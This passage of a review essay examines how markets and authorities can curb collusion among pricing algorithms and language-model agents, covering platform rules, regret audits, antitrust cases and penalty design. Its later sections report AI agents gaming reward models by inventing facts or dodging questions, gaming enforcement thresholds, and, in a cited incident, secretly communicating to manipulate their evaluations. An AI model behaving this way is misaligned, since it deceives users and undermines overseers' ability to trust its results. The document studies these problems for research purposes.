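People played under two rules and then voted on which to use for a final, paid round. The learned rule won against each of three alternatives:

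| Alternative | Vote for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Split the fund equally | 66.2% |
| Return 1.6 times each player's own contribution | 60.8% |
| Pay by the share of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |

It had no reliable lead over the last alternative when starting coins were most unequal. It won 62.4% of the vote against human referees who had practised for about an hour and earned money for each vote.

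The researchers trained another planner on virtual players that only maximised their own income. When the starting coins were unequal, this planner favoured the poorer majority so heavily that the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. People preferred the planner trained on imitated humans by 57.2% to 42.8%. When all players started with 10 coins, the two planners did equally well. Models of purely selfish behaviour may therefore be misleading in only some settings.

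### Ostrom's principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, some of them for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. The simulations bear on about half of them:

| Principle | Evidence from the simulations |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries on who may use the resource | Supported: the agent that defended a territory kept its stock healthy, but incomes became unequal |
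| Rules that suit local conditions | Supported: offers that varied with the size of the pool did better than fixed formulas |
| Users help to make the rules | Unclear: self-made laws may have helped when fish were plentiful, but not when they were scarce |
| Monitoring by users or people accountable to them | Not tested |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Partly supported: short exclusions did better than permanent ones, but nobody compared them with escalating penalties |
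| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Not tested |
| Outside governments respect the users' right to organise | Not tested |
| Large systems built up from smaller ones | Not tested |

The result only partly supports boundaries, because the communities Ostrom studied limited the resource to a group of users who shared it, whereas the agent with the beam kept everyone else out.

The most serious gap in these studies is monitoring. In GovSim, every catch becomes public at the end of the month, and the players in Koster and colleagues' study could see what each of the others had returned. A fisher who could catch 20 tons and report only 10 would collect the payment for restraint and avoid both the contract's charge and the penalty.

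## Which market rules make learned collusion harder?

A market designer, unlike a fishing community, wants cooperation among the participants to fail. The designer can, for example, change which sellers buyers see or what sellers find out after each sale, rather than police sellers that have made no agreement.

### Showing buyers the cheaper seller

Online marketplaces already choose which offers customers see first. On Amazon, the seller whose offer is the default for a product (the "buy box") may receive 80% or more of the sales. *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) tested whether a marketplace could use this power against collusion. The paper's simpler rule shows buyers only the cheapest seller, chosen at random if several are tied for the lowest price.

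They tested the rule on pairs of Q-learners in the standard market and judged it by consumer surplus, meaning what the available products are worth to buyers minus what buyers pay. Prices fell by 7%, but so did consumer surplus, because many buyers would have preferred the product they could no longer see. When the products were almost identical, buyers lost little variety, and consumer surplus rose by 35%.

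Sellers can still collude under this rule by charging the same high price and sharing the display. With two sellers, each gets half the monopoly profit on average. A seller that undercuts gets all of it once, then nothing if a price war follows. In that case, undercutting is more profitable than colluding only if the discount factor is below 0.5, and the simulated sellers used 0.95.

A second rule makes it harder to punish a seller that breaks from collusion with a price war. The displayed seller keeps its place next period unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. In the main simulations, the margin was 0.3 and the lowest possible price was 1, which was also the unit cost. No rival can undercut a price of 1.30 by more than 0.3, so a seller that charges 1.30 can keep its place forever. If buyers see only that seller, it earns about 0.283 per period. Two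 sellers that share the monopoly profit earn about 0.276 each, so in theory each would do better by charging 1.30 and taking the display, however patient it is.

Johnson and colleagues found that Q-learners responded strongly to this dynamic rule:

| Rule | Products | Change in price | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the cheapest | Distinct | −7% | −7% |
| Show the cheapest | Almost identical | −8% | +35% |
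| Dynamic | Distinct | −18% | +25% |
| Dynamic | Almost identical | −15% | +75% |

The dynamic figures come from the best settings, in which 96% or 99% of buyers saw only one seller. When all buyers saw only one, consumer surplus dropped sharply. A seller that no buyer sees earns nothing at almost any price, so its algorithm has little to learn from. The algorithms also had no information about which seller held the protected place. When the researchers added that information, the best gain for distinct products rose from 25% to 50%. A marketplace could therefore make its rule less effective by keeping it secret.

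The gains also depend on how the sellers learn. The researchers varied the sellers' learning rate and how quickly their exploration fades, with 70% of buyers seeing one seller. For distinct products, the dynamic rule raised consumer surplus in 68% of the combinations, and the simpler rule did so in 13%.

In the published version, Johnson and colleagues (2023) attribute the low prices to the sellers' difficulty in taking turns and splitting profits. To keep prices low this way, the marketplace has to favour one of two otherwise equal sellers because of its past prices, and the other seller may call this unfair. The favoured seller also loses its protection if its costs rise and it raises its price in response. And sellers could move part of the price into delivery charges unless the marketplace compares the full amount that buyers pay.

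### Letting the platform learn the rule

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022), a platform learns its own display rule, which sets a price ceiling and hides every seller above it. In each training episode, two Q-learning sellers first adapt to the rule for 50,000 steps, during which the platform earns no reward. The sellers then stop learning for 30 steps, and the platform's reward is the consumer surplus in those steps. The reward therefore depends on the prices a rule eventually leads to. When the platform instead earned rewards while the sellers were still adapting, its rules did no better than the dynamic rule of Johnson and colleagues.

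With the two-part training, consumer surplus came close to its maximum. The sellers could choose from five prices, and both settled on about 1.24, the lowest one above cost. This is well below the Nash price of 1.473, so the platform prevented collusion and also, in effect, imposed a price control.

A fixed price ceiling can fail when sellers' costs rise. When the researchers raised the sellers' unit cost from 1 to 1.38 and then to 1.67, consumer surplus under a fixed ceiling fell to zero. They then retrained the platform with random prices in 40% of the reward steps to expose it to unexpected prices. The fixed ceiling still failed, but a ceiling that varied with the sellers' current prices let higher-cost sellers in and still limited collusion at the original cost.

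But a ceiling that rises with prices gives low-cost sellers a reason to price like high-cost ones. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022; extended October 2026) tests this with a unit cost of 1 or 1.5 that the platform cannot see. It compares a learned rule with a fixed ceiling of 1.55 and with a handwritten rule that sets the ceiling at the cheaper seller's price, but never below 1.31 or above 1.55.

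| Rule | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | 0.643 |
| Handwritten rule | 0.736 |
| Learned rule, average of 25 training runs | 0.697 |
| Learned rule, best runs | 0.755 |

The learned rules beat the fixed ceiling by 8.4% on average, but five of the 25 did worse. Under the handwritten rule, low-cost sellers settled at 1.31 in 20 of 25 tests. In three of the other five, they stayed at 1.55, where high-cost sellers also end up. One of the best learned rules brought low-cost sellers down to 1.31 in every test.

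The two rules differ only when the sellers charge different prices. Sellers try many unequal prices while learning, so the learned rule could steer them towards 1.31 before they settled. This advantage may disappear with sellers that learn differently, which the researchers did not test. For now the handwritten rule looks like the safer choice, since it does almost as well and anyone can read it.

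### What bidders pay and what they find out

Bidders in an auction collude by keeping prices low, at the seller's expense. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had Q-learners without memory bid against each other repeatedly. The learners often ended up bidding far below what the item was worth to them in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but they did not in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

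Suppose an item is worth 10 to each of two bidders and one of them bids 3. In a first-price auction, the other bidder earns 6 by bidding 4 but only 2 by bidding 8, so it learns to outbid its rival by as little as possible. After experimenting, such bidders easily return to low bids together. In a second-price auction, the other bidder pays 3 and earns 7 whether it bids 4 or 8, so it gains nothing by keeping its bid low.

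Switching to second-price auctions gives less protection against bidders that can make an agreement. One can bid 10 while the other bids 0, so the first wins and pays nothing. The second cannot profit by breaking the agreement, because it would have to pay 10 to win. In a first-price auction, the designated winner has to bid low to benefit, so its partner can profitably outbid it. Second-price auctions, which make collusion harder for Q-learners, could therefore make it easier for language-model agents that can message each other.

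The auctioneer can also keep the first-price format and tell bidders after each auction what the lowest winning bid would have been. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that this made bidding more competitive. A bidder that knows this figure can calculate what each of its possible bids would have earned without trying them all.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) studied the same kind of feedback for sellers in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*. In Hartline's summary of their main result, Q-learners without memory reached competitive prices when they learned what they would have earned at every price, and higher prices when they learned only what they earned at the price they charged. Suppose both sellers in Rawat's market charge 5 and earn 20. With full feedback, each seller also learns that it would have earned 21 by charging 4 and 18 by charging 3. It can then correct all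 three estimates at once, so an outdated estimate cannot keep it from undercutting the other seller.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that the sellers in this experiment were myopic, caring only about immediate profit. Feedback about today's profits does not show how a rival will respond tomorrow. A patient seller that expects a price cut to start a price war may keep its price at 5 even though it knows that 4 would have earned more today. Full feedback is therefore much less effective against collusion sustained by threats than against collusion that results from incomplete learning.

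A marketplace that knows its customers' demand could supply these figures, but sharing information with sellers can also hurt buyers. Hickok (2024) simulates a platform that uses its private knowledge of demand to recommend prices. When the firms used pricing algorithms, the recommendations reduced average consumer surplus by 31%. The effect probably depends on whether the information shows a seller the gain from undercutting or the most that buyers will pay.

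Marketplaces could also hide sellers' prices from their competitors. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) reports that earlier work by Calvano and colleagues found that making rivals' actions harder to observe weakened collusion only modestly. If the marketplace had to hide prices from buyers too, they would find it harder to compare offers.

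### Separating sellers that learned together

Q-learners with frozen policies lose most of their coordination when they meet a new partner, which suggests breaking up established pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso mention doing this through the entry of new competitors, rotation or retraining. They limit the claim to frozen policies because sellers that keep learning can rebuild their coordination over tens of thousands of periods.

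How often sellers need retraining to prevent collusion depends on how often they set prices. Suppose they take 50,000 pricing periods to rebuild collusion after each retraining. If they set prices every hour, that is nearly six years, so annual retraining would keep interrupting them. If they set prices every minute, it is only five weeks, and annual retraining would leave prices high for most of the year.

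Retraining also burdens customers, because the seller has to experiment with prices again. Firms could avoid most of the disruption by training their software in advance against a copy of the rival's program. If both firms buy their software from one supplier, the supplier could train the two programs together. Rotation would also do little against language models, some of which settle on high prices with sellers they have not interacted with before.

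Entry is the most useful of the three because a new competitor can lower prices even when the existing firms are not colluding. A regulator can make entry easier, but it cannot make a new firm enter each time the existing ones learn to collude.

### Auditing regret instead of intent

Investigators may find no plan to collude in a Q-learner's code, because nobody wrote one. Hartline proposes that regulators instead examine a seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned against the prices its rivals actually charged. The audit uses a strict version called swap regret. For each price a seller charged, the auditor checks whether another price would have earned more on the days the seller charged it. A seller behaves competitively if this missed profit approaches zero over time.

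The audit needs data on prices and sales but no access to the software. It also avoids the dispute over what keeps prices high, because a seller that doesn't undercut misses the same profit whether it is avoiding a price war or has never learned to undercut. Any seller can pass by using a suitable learning algorithm, whatever its competitors do.

Regulators would have to audit every seller. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market, the no-regret seller that learned to charge 0.99 could pass the audit. Its competitor, which randomly charged either 0.48 or 1, would fail badly, because it could have earned about four times as much by always charging 0.98.

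To estimate what other prices would have earned, the auditor needs some days on which the seller charged them. Hartline gives the order of magnitude of the data required:

rounds ≈ constant × (kP / (er))² × log(k/d)

Here k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, e is the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price, r is the regret the regulator tolerates, and d is the chance of a wrong result. A seller that experiments half as often must supply four times as much data. With 15 prices up to 2, e and r at 0.01, d at 0.05 and a constant of 1, the formula gives about 500 billion rounds. This is a worst-case guarantee and a practical test might need far less data, but the requirement is a serious obstacle for a shop that changes its prices once a day.

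Another problem is that an auditor may not know the sellers' costs. Hartline's audit handles this in the sellers' favor by using whatever unit cost makes their regret smallest. If each unit costs c in Rawat's market, the Nash price is (10 + 2c)/3, which is 4 at the true cost of 1 and 5 at a cost of 2.5. Two sellers that keep their prices at 5 therefore look perfectly competitive to an auditor who doesn't know their costs. Hartline reports a simulation in which Q-learners passed the audit because their prices would have been competitive at higher costs.

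Invoices would help in this example because an auditor who knew the cost was 1 would find the missed profit. But a firm can have a cost that no invoice shows, such as the value of keeping scarce stock for later customers. A small shop that just prices badly can also fail the audit. Hartline accepts this because the audit tests whether a seller competes, not whether it colludes. A court might still hesitate to fine a shop for pricing badly.

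Sivachandran and Paleja propose changing the sellers' own algorithms to discourage collusion. They subtract a penalty from a seller's reward if the seller prices differently after a rival undercuts it than after a rival keeps its price high. They prove that no learned equilibrium can rely on a threat of punishment if the penalty is large enough, and collusion fell substantially in their simulations.

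The penalty also applies to ordinary competition, since a competitive seller often lowers its price when a rival does. A seller that charges a high price whatever its rival does avoids the penalty, although a regret audit could catch it. To deal with this, the researchers add a second component that pushes sellers towards the competitive price, but they have no proof that it works. Firms would also have little reason to install a penalty that lowers their profits.

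### Shared and independent algorithms in law

US antitrust law generally requires an agreement between firms. EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. Both let a firm watch and respond to its competitors' prices. Brero and colleagues therefore think independently learned collusion is unlikely to break the law.

The law applies more clearly when people use an algorithm to carry out an agreement, or when competitors share an algorithm. Johnson and colleagues noted in 2020 that the cases so far had all involved people as well as machines. In one case, which the US Department of Justice announced in 2015, the poster seller David Topkins pleaded guilty to fixing prices on Amazon's marketplace. He and his competitors had agreed on prices and used pricing software to implement the agreement.

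Under EU law, companies can collude illegally by knowingly going along with a limit in shared software, even if they never contact each other. The administrator of Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system, sent travel agencies a message about limiting discounts, and the software then capped discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a court may presume agencies took part in a concerted practice if they knew of the message, unless they publicly distanced themselves from it or reported it to the authorities.

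In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The complaint centred on competing landlords giving RealPage confidential data, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. Sivachandran and Paleja present the case as an example of pricing systems that learned to act like a cartel, but independent Q-learners share no such data. The department's proposed settlement of November 2025 would stop the software from using competitors' confidential data to set rents, and would require any such data used to train it to be at least 12 months old.

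Competing firms do not break US law just by using the same software supplier. In August 2025, a US federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs were no longer arguing that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. Two firms with identical software can therefore comply with US law if each program uses only its own firm's data and public prices, even if the programs learn to keep prices high.

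*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices across a competitive market without any collusion, and that antitrust law cannot solve this problem. But a marketplace can design its display rules to favour cheaper sellers without having to prove how the others set their prices.

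## Which audits, penalties and rule changes hold up once agents adapt?

A regret audit can expose a seller that overcharges, but the seller has no reason to stop unless a penalty follows. The standard way to set the size of a penalty goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated breaking the law as a calculation of gains and losses. That calculation can fail for learning agents, because they may not know the penalty and can change whatever the authority checks.

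### How large a penalty has to be

A breach is unprofitable when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

In Rawat's market, two sellers that both charge 5 instead of 4 each gain 2 a day. If an authority catches one day of overcharging in ten, the fine has to exceed 20 to make overcharging unprofitable, or 200 if it catches only one in a hundred.

The gain and the chance of detection must be measured over the same period. If the 10% chance applies to a whole month of overcharging, the gain is 60 and the fine has to exceed 600. The fine also has to be higher if the authority sometimes punishes innocent sellers. If it fines them 4% of the time, overcharging adds only six percentage points to a seller's risk of being fined, so the fine for a day of overcharging has to exceed 33 instead of 20.

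A fixed fine either stops the breach or hardly affects it. Suppose the sellers charge 5.5, which earns each of them 20.25, and face a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 20. They keep 18.25 on average, still more than the 18 they would earn by competing, and a slightly lower price would not reduce the fine. Damages that grow with the overcharge do give them a reason to lower the price. If a detected seller pays 2.5 times the amount it overcharged, the sellers' most profitable joint price falls to 5, and at five times the amount it falls to 4. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) cites a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines likewise leave a cartel's long-run price unchanged, while higher damages lower it.

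### Why learning agents may respond differently

The condition assumes that an agent knows the odds and the penalty. A Q-learner knows neither until a fine arrives, so the same expected fine can make it too cautious or not cautious enough. If it overcharges for 100 days with a 1% daily chance of a fine, it has a 37% chance of never being fined, in which case the high price will look better than it is. If a fine of 200 arrives, a learning rate of 0.15 lowers the agent's estimate for that price by 30 in one step, fifteen times the daily gain.

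The condition also assumes that agents choose whatever earns them the most. The Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested missed large gains from undercutting, so an authority cannot count on similar agents to respond to a penalty just because doing so would earn them more.

Agents can also hide a violation and keep the gain from it, and larger fines make hiding more valuable. If a disguise cuts the chance of detection from 10% to 2%, it saves the agent an average of 1.6 when the fine is 20 and 16 when the fine is 200. Larger fines also did little to stop the exploits in SocioHack, which rarely triggered a penalty.

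Garra's experiment suggests that agents can respond to a penalty they don't know about if it regularly reduces their profit. Two copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices in the standard market, using Fish and colleagues' profit-focused prompt. Without regulation, the collusion index was 0.57. A warning in the prompt that the market was monitored lowered it to 0.24, and damages lowered it to 0.08. Garra subtracted the expected value of the damages from profit in every period instead of imposing them at random. The sellers saw only the reduced profit, and their plans contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

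These results come from seven runs per condition. The simulation also gave the regulator the exact Nash and monopoly prices, which a real authority would have to estimate.

### A written ban against enforced rules

*Institutional AI* tests enforcement in a Cournot market, a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. Two firms each make products A and B. In the 2024 experiment that the paper replicates, each product sells for 100 − Q/2, where Q is the firms' combined output of that product. One firm makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other has the opposite costs.

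If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 a round. If they instead divide the market, each makes only its lower-cost product. Output of each product then falls from 73 units to 60, the price rises from 63 to 70, and each firm earns 1,800 a round, about 356 more than under competition.

Language models ran the firms under three regimes:

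- No rules: the prompt described the market and the goal of long-run profit.
- A written ban: the prompt also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that firms' decisions might be monitored. Firms that ignored it faced no consequences.
- Enforced rules: a public file set out how a firm could move between good standing, a warning, a fine and a suspension, and how it could recover.

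Under the enforced rules, an ordinary computer program compared each round's output and market shares with fixed thresholds. Firms that kept exceeding them received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension. Firms earned credits for rounds without violations, and these credits reduced their fines. Before each decision, every firm read its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

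Deterrence depends heavily on detection here. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so if a firm risks one such fine per round, the chance of detection has to exceed 56% to make dividing the market unprofitable. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance of detection is enough.

The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairs matched a model with itself and three matched different models. Each pair played 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. The collusion score runs from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). It depends on how far each firm specialises in one product and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with the competitive outcome.

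| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score of all six pairs. The ban had no consistent effect, lowering the Grok pair's score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising the GPT pair's from 2.93 to 3.60. Garra's warning, by contrast, reduced prices, though the two experiments used different models, markets and wording.

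This program issued 303 warnings, imposed 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times, taking action in all but nine of the 90 runs. The threat of penalties evidently failed to deter many firms, which broke the rules first and changed course, if at all, after a sanction.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Firms under the enforced rules received regular feedback and advice to diversify, while firms under the ban read the same text every round. The researchers had also tuned the enforced rules in pilot runs. A group that received the feedback and advice but paid no fines would have helped separate the effects.

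### A score that firms could satisfy without competing

The program checked for specialisation and dominance, the same things the collusion score measures. Firms could therefore reduce their score without lowering prices. Suppose both firms make 30 units of each product. Both products then sell for 70, the same as in a divided market, and each firm earns 1,500, more than it would by competing. Their collusion score would still be 0, because neither firm specialises or dominates. The program has a separate check for outputs that stay unusually similar, which might catch them.

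Total profits fell by 16% under the enforced rules, but part of the drop came from fines, so it does not show how much buyers gained.

*Institutional AI* warns that agents may learn to game its fixed thresholds, and recommends searching for cycles of misbehaviour that cost nothing. For example, a firm could divide the market until it receives a warning, which carries no fine, then comply until the warning expires and start again. On average, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round, and five rounds of a divided market are worth almost 1,800 to each firm.

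The models in this experiment did not train on the market's rewards, so they had little chance to perfect such a cycle. The researchers suggest training future models on profit after penalties. That would teach the models what the program punishes but also give them far more practice at avoiding detection.

### Frequent small fines or rare large ones

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, put audits into training itself. Their agents are small language models that learn to write answers that please a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human judge. The researchers compare the agent to a firm and the reward model to its regulator. Two larger reward models provide a better measure of quality. The researchers call the part of the regulator's score that quality does not justify rent:

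rent = regulator's score − quality score

Without audits, 41–66% of the agents' gain in score was rent. How they gained it depended on the regulator's weaknesses. Agents trained on a regulator that favoured confident detail invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97–100% of tests, up from 83–95%. Agents trained on one that favoured signs of diligence left 67–98% of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

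The researchers then audited a random share of answers during training. An answer that escaped the audit kept the regulator's score. An audited answer received

quality score − F × (rent above a tolerance)

Suppose an answer scores 2 with the regulator but only 1 for quality, and the tolerance is 0.4. Its rent is 1, of which 0.6 is above the tolerance. The answer earns 2 if it isn't audited, but an audit reduces that to −2 if F is 5 and to −29 if F is 50.

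Wang and colleagues varied the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty, F, keeping their product at 1. By Becker's reasoning, all the combinations should deter equally well. The win rate below is how often two judge models rated the agent's answers after this training above those it gave before.

| Chance of an audit | F | Win rate | Share of the score gain that was rent |
|---|---|---|---|
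| No audits | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |

Rare, severe audits halved the share of rent but barely improved the answers. One reason is that a few enormous fines dominated the training updates, so the agent learned little from its other answers. Most of the benefit came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%. Quadrupling it to 20% added only half a percentage point to the win rate.

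The combinations are not quite equal, because an audit removes the answer's rent as well as imposing a fine. For the answer above, the expected fine is always 0.6, but the expected loss of rent is 0.02 with 2% audits and 0.2 with 20% audits. The total expected loss is therefore about 30% higher with frequent audits. Frequent audits also give the agent more frequent feedback about what a good answer is. To measure this effect, the researchers ran 5% audits that removed the rent but imposed no fine. The win rate rose by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points when audits also imposed fines. The researchers did not repeat this test with 20% audits, where the effect would matter most.

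Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which examined an answer whenever the regulator scored it much higher than a second reward model did. Per audit, these improved the answers about as much as random audits did. The targeted audits were meant to cover 5% of answers, but the share rose to 8.2% as the two reward models' scores diverged during training.

The agents may have learned to stay just below the threshold for a targeted audit. Under targeted audits, the number of answers in that range was 3.7% higher than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits, but the difference could be due to chance. Tax economists call this pattern bunching and look for it just below income thresholds.

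The experiment is small, with agents of one to two billion parameters, two or three runs per condition, and a single pairing of agent and regulator across all the audits. The evidence against rare, large fines is also most relevant to agents that learn only from experience, whereas a company can read about fines it has never had to pay.

### Audits that agents know about in advance

Rare audits with large penalties look much better if agents know the audit rates. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an authority that pays out on claims, such as applications for benefits, and audits some of them. The authority first commits to a probability of auditing each type of claim. Claimants then do whatever earns them the most, and if several equilibria are possible, the authority gets the one that is worst for it. In this model, an audit always exposes a false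 claim and never penalises an honest one, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment.

In one of their examples, half the claimants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If the chance of a check is p, a claimant entitled to 1 can expect 2 − 4p from lying and 1 from telling the truth, so lying is the better choice until p reaches 25%. Just beyond that point, the authority's payoff, which includes a cost of 1 per check, jumps from 0.25 to about 1.87. Raising the rate from 26% to 35% lowers the payoff by only about 0.05. An authority that is unsure of the threshold should therefore check somewhat too often rather than too seldom.

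With many types of claim, the authority has to stop liars from simply moving to the one it checks least. To make every false claim worth the same amount u, it checks claims of type k at the rate

p(k) = (payment(k) − u) / penalty(k)

If u is 1 and the penalty is twice the payment, it checks 25% of claims for a payment of 2 and 37.5% of claims for a payment of 4. The main result is a fast method for finding near-optimal checking rates. An exact optimum may not exist, because the best rate can be just above a threshold at which some claimants would still lie.

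Das and colleagues also prove that higher penalties never hurt the authority, since it can double the penalty and halve the checks without changing any incentive. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but the proof assumes that claimants know the exact odds and respond to them perfectly. It also assumes that checks never penalise honest claimants. If they do, a larger penalty harms those claimants more.

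### Auditors who stop looking

The authority in this theory always carries out the checks it has announced. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, instead model an auditor that checks only when doing so pays. Successful deterrence then undermines itself, because an auditor with few breaches to find has little reason to keep looking. The two sides' incentives balance when

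share who comply = (c − a) / (c + w)

audit rate = g / S

Here c is the auditor's reward for catching a breach, a is the cost of an audit, and w is an extra cost if the audited agent complied. An agent gains g from a breach and loses S if caught.

Suppose c is 10, a is 1, w is 2, g is 2 and S is 20. Then 75% comply and the auditor checks 10% of the time. Doubling the penalty S to 40 halves the audit rate to 5% and leaves compliance at 75%. Doubling the auditor's reward c to 20 raises compliance to 86%. An authority that wants more compliance must therefore ensure that someone still has a reason to audit when breaches are rare, or commit to an audit rate, as in Das and colleagues' model.

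In Agarwal and colleagues' model, behaviour cycles instead of settling at this balance, because fewer audits encourage breaches and more breaches attract audits. The researchers therefore use an outer program to change the rewards during training. It chooses a set of rewards, lets the agents learn under it, measures the result and chooses again. In a test with a seven-billion-parameter language model, one agent wrote code and another checked it. Changing the rewards this way cut hallucinations by 52% compared with the best alternatives the researchers tried.

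### Fixed, patched and learned rules

Fixed rules let agents learn the consequences of their actions. In Das and colleagues' model, an authority gains nothing by waiting to see a round's claims before setting its audit rates, as long as penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments and no single claimant can affect the overall pattern. But this result assumes that an audit measures the right thing. When agents can satisfy the measure without behaving as intended, as the two Cournot firms could by making 30 units of each product, more audits of the same kind won't help.

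Revising the rules after each exploit addresses such gaps, but only once someone has profited from them. A patch can also miss the mechanism behind the exploit, as SocioHack's patches often did.

Rules that are continuously updated from results can respond to an exploit before anyone has identified it. Das and colleagues give an algorithm for an authority that does not know how many claimants are entitled to what, and it works even if the mix changes every round. The algorithm tries different sets of audit rates and increasingly favours those that have worked well. Its average shortfall per round shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

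That shortfall is measured against the best fixed set of rates, so the algorithm shows that an authority can learn a good fixed rule, not that constantly changing rules are better. It also assumes that claimants see each new set of rates and adapt at once. If agents adapt slowly and the rule-maker revises a rule too soon, it will have judged that rule by behaviour left over from the previous one, as in one version of Brero and colleagues' marketplace.

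New kinds of agents are another reason to revisit a rule. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) organised language-model agents according to seven historical systems of government and compared them with a single agent. On 23 office-type tasks, the gap between the best and worst arrangement was 57 to 61 percentage points, and each of the three language models tested did best under a different arrangement.

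An arrangement based on China's Tang dynasty, in which a reviewer could send plans back for revision, scored 88% with MiniMax M2.5 and 27% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a third model, Kimi K2.5, the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and the agents ran out of steps on 18 of the 23 tasks. On a harder set of 104 tasks, the gaps shrank to 8–12 points.

Fei and colleagues measured how well the agents completed tasks, not whether they gamed the rules, and ran each combination once. No arrangement changed during a run, so the study does not show that switching between arrangements would help. It does suggest that a review procedure that works with one model can fail when that model is replaced.

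### What frequent revision costs

Agents that understand how an authority revises its rules can exploit the revisions. Suppose a breach gains an agent 10 a year and the penalty is 40. The authority audits 30% of agents after a year with many breaches and 10% after a clean year. The expected penalty is 12 in a 30% year, so the agents comply, and 4 in a 10% year, so they breach. As a result, they breach every other year. A constant audit rate of 26% would deter them every year, but it would require more audits than the alternating policy, which averages 20%.

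The agents in this example influence the authority just by behaving well at the right time, but others may do so more directly. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that agents may collude, collect credits for superficial contributions or gain control of the bodies that judge them. They may also develop informal conventions that bypass the official rules.

Törnberg cites a July 2026 incident in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations. A rule-maker that learned from those evaluations would have learned partly from results the agents had manipulated.

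Törnberg proposes continuing to revise the rules while keeping their goals and acceptable risks under human authority. He would test each change by comparing matched groups of agents working under the old and new rules. Such tests are much easier with agents than with people, because researchers can run copies of the same agents under both sets of rules. The tests would have to last long enough for the agents to look for weaknesses in the new rules, since a rule may work well only until they find one.

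## How far do results from simulated economies apply to real institutions?

Most institutions govern people and firms, which researchers cannot copy and test as they can programs. A simulated result is more likely to apply to real institutions if it changes little when researchers alter the simulation. A few studies also include direct evidence from human players or real businesses.

### The Lucas critique

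In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas explained why a relation that holds under one government rule may fail under another. The large economic models of his time had roughly this form:

next state = F(current state, government actions, θ, chance)

Here θ is a set of numbers that economists estimated from past data, such as how much of each extra dollar households spend. To predict the effect of a new rule, they changed the government's actions in the formula and left θ alone. But θ reflects people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do, so a new rule can change θ too.

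Consumer spending is one of Lucas's examples. Suppose households spend 90% of any income they expect to last and save any windfall. If half of the past variation in income came from lasting changes, the data will show households spending 45 cents of each extra dollar. Now suppose the government introduces a permanent payment of $100 a month to each household. The old estimate predicts $45 of extra spending a month, but households that trust the payments to last will spend $90. If the government instead makes a single payment of $100, they will save it all.

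The estimate of 45 cents was correct under the old rules. Lucas accepted that the models of his time made good short-term forecasts, but argued that this was no evidence they could predict the effects of a new rule.

### What learning agents can and cannot adapt

Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". This is partly right, because its taxpayers learn how to respond to each tax schedule. *ADAGE* (Evans, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim for a general framework in which agents and their environment adapt to each other.

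Researchers still choose the agents' goals, what they can observe and what they can do. In Gather-Trade-Build, 44 of a taxpayer's 50 possible actions are offers to buy or sell wood or stone, and none lets the taxpayer set up a company to turn wages into profits.

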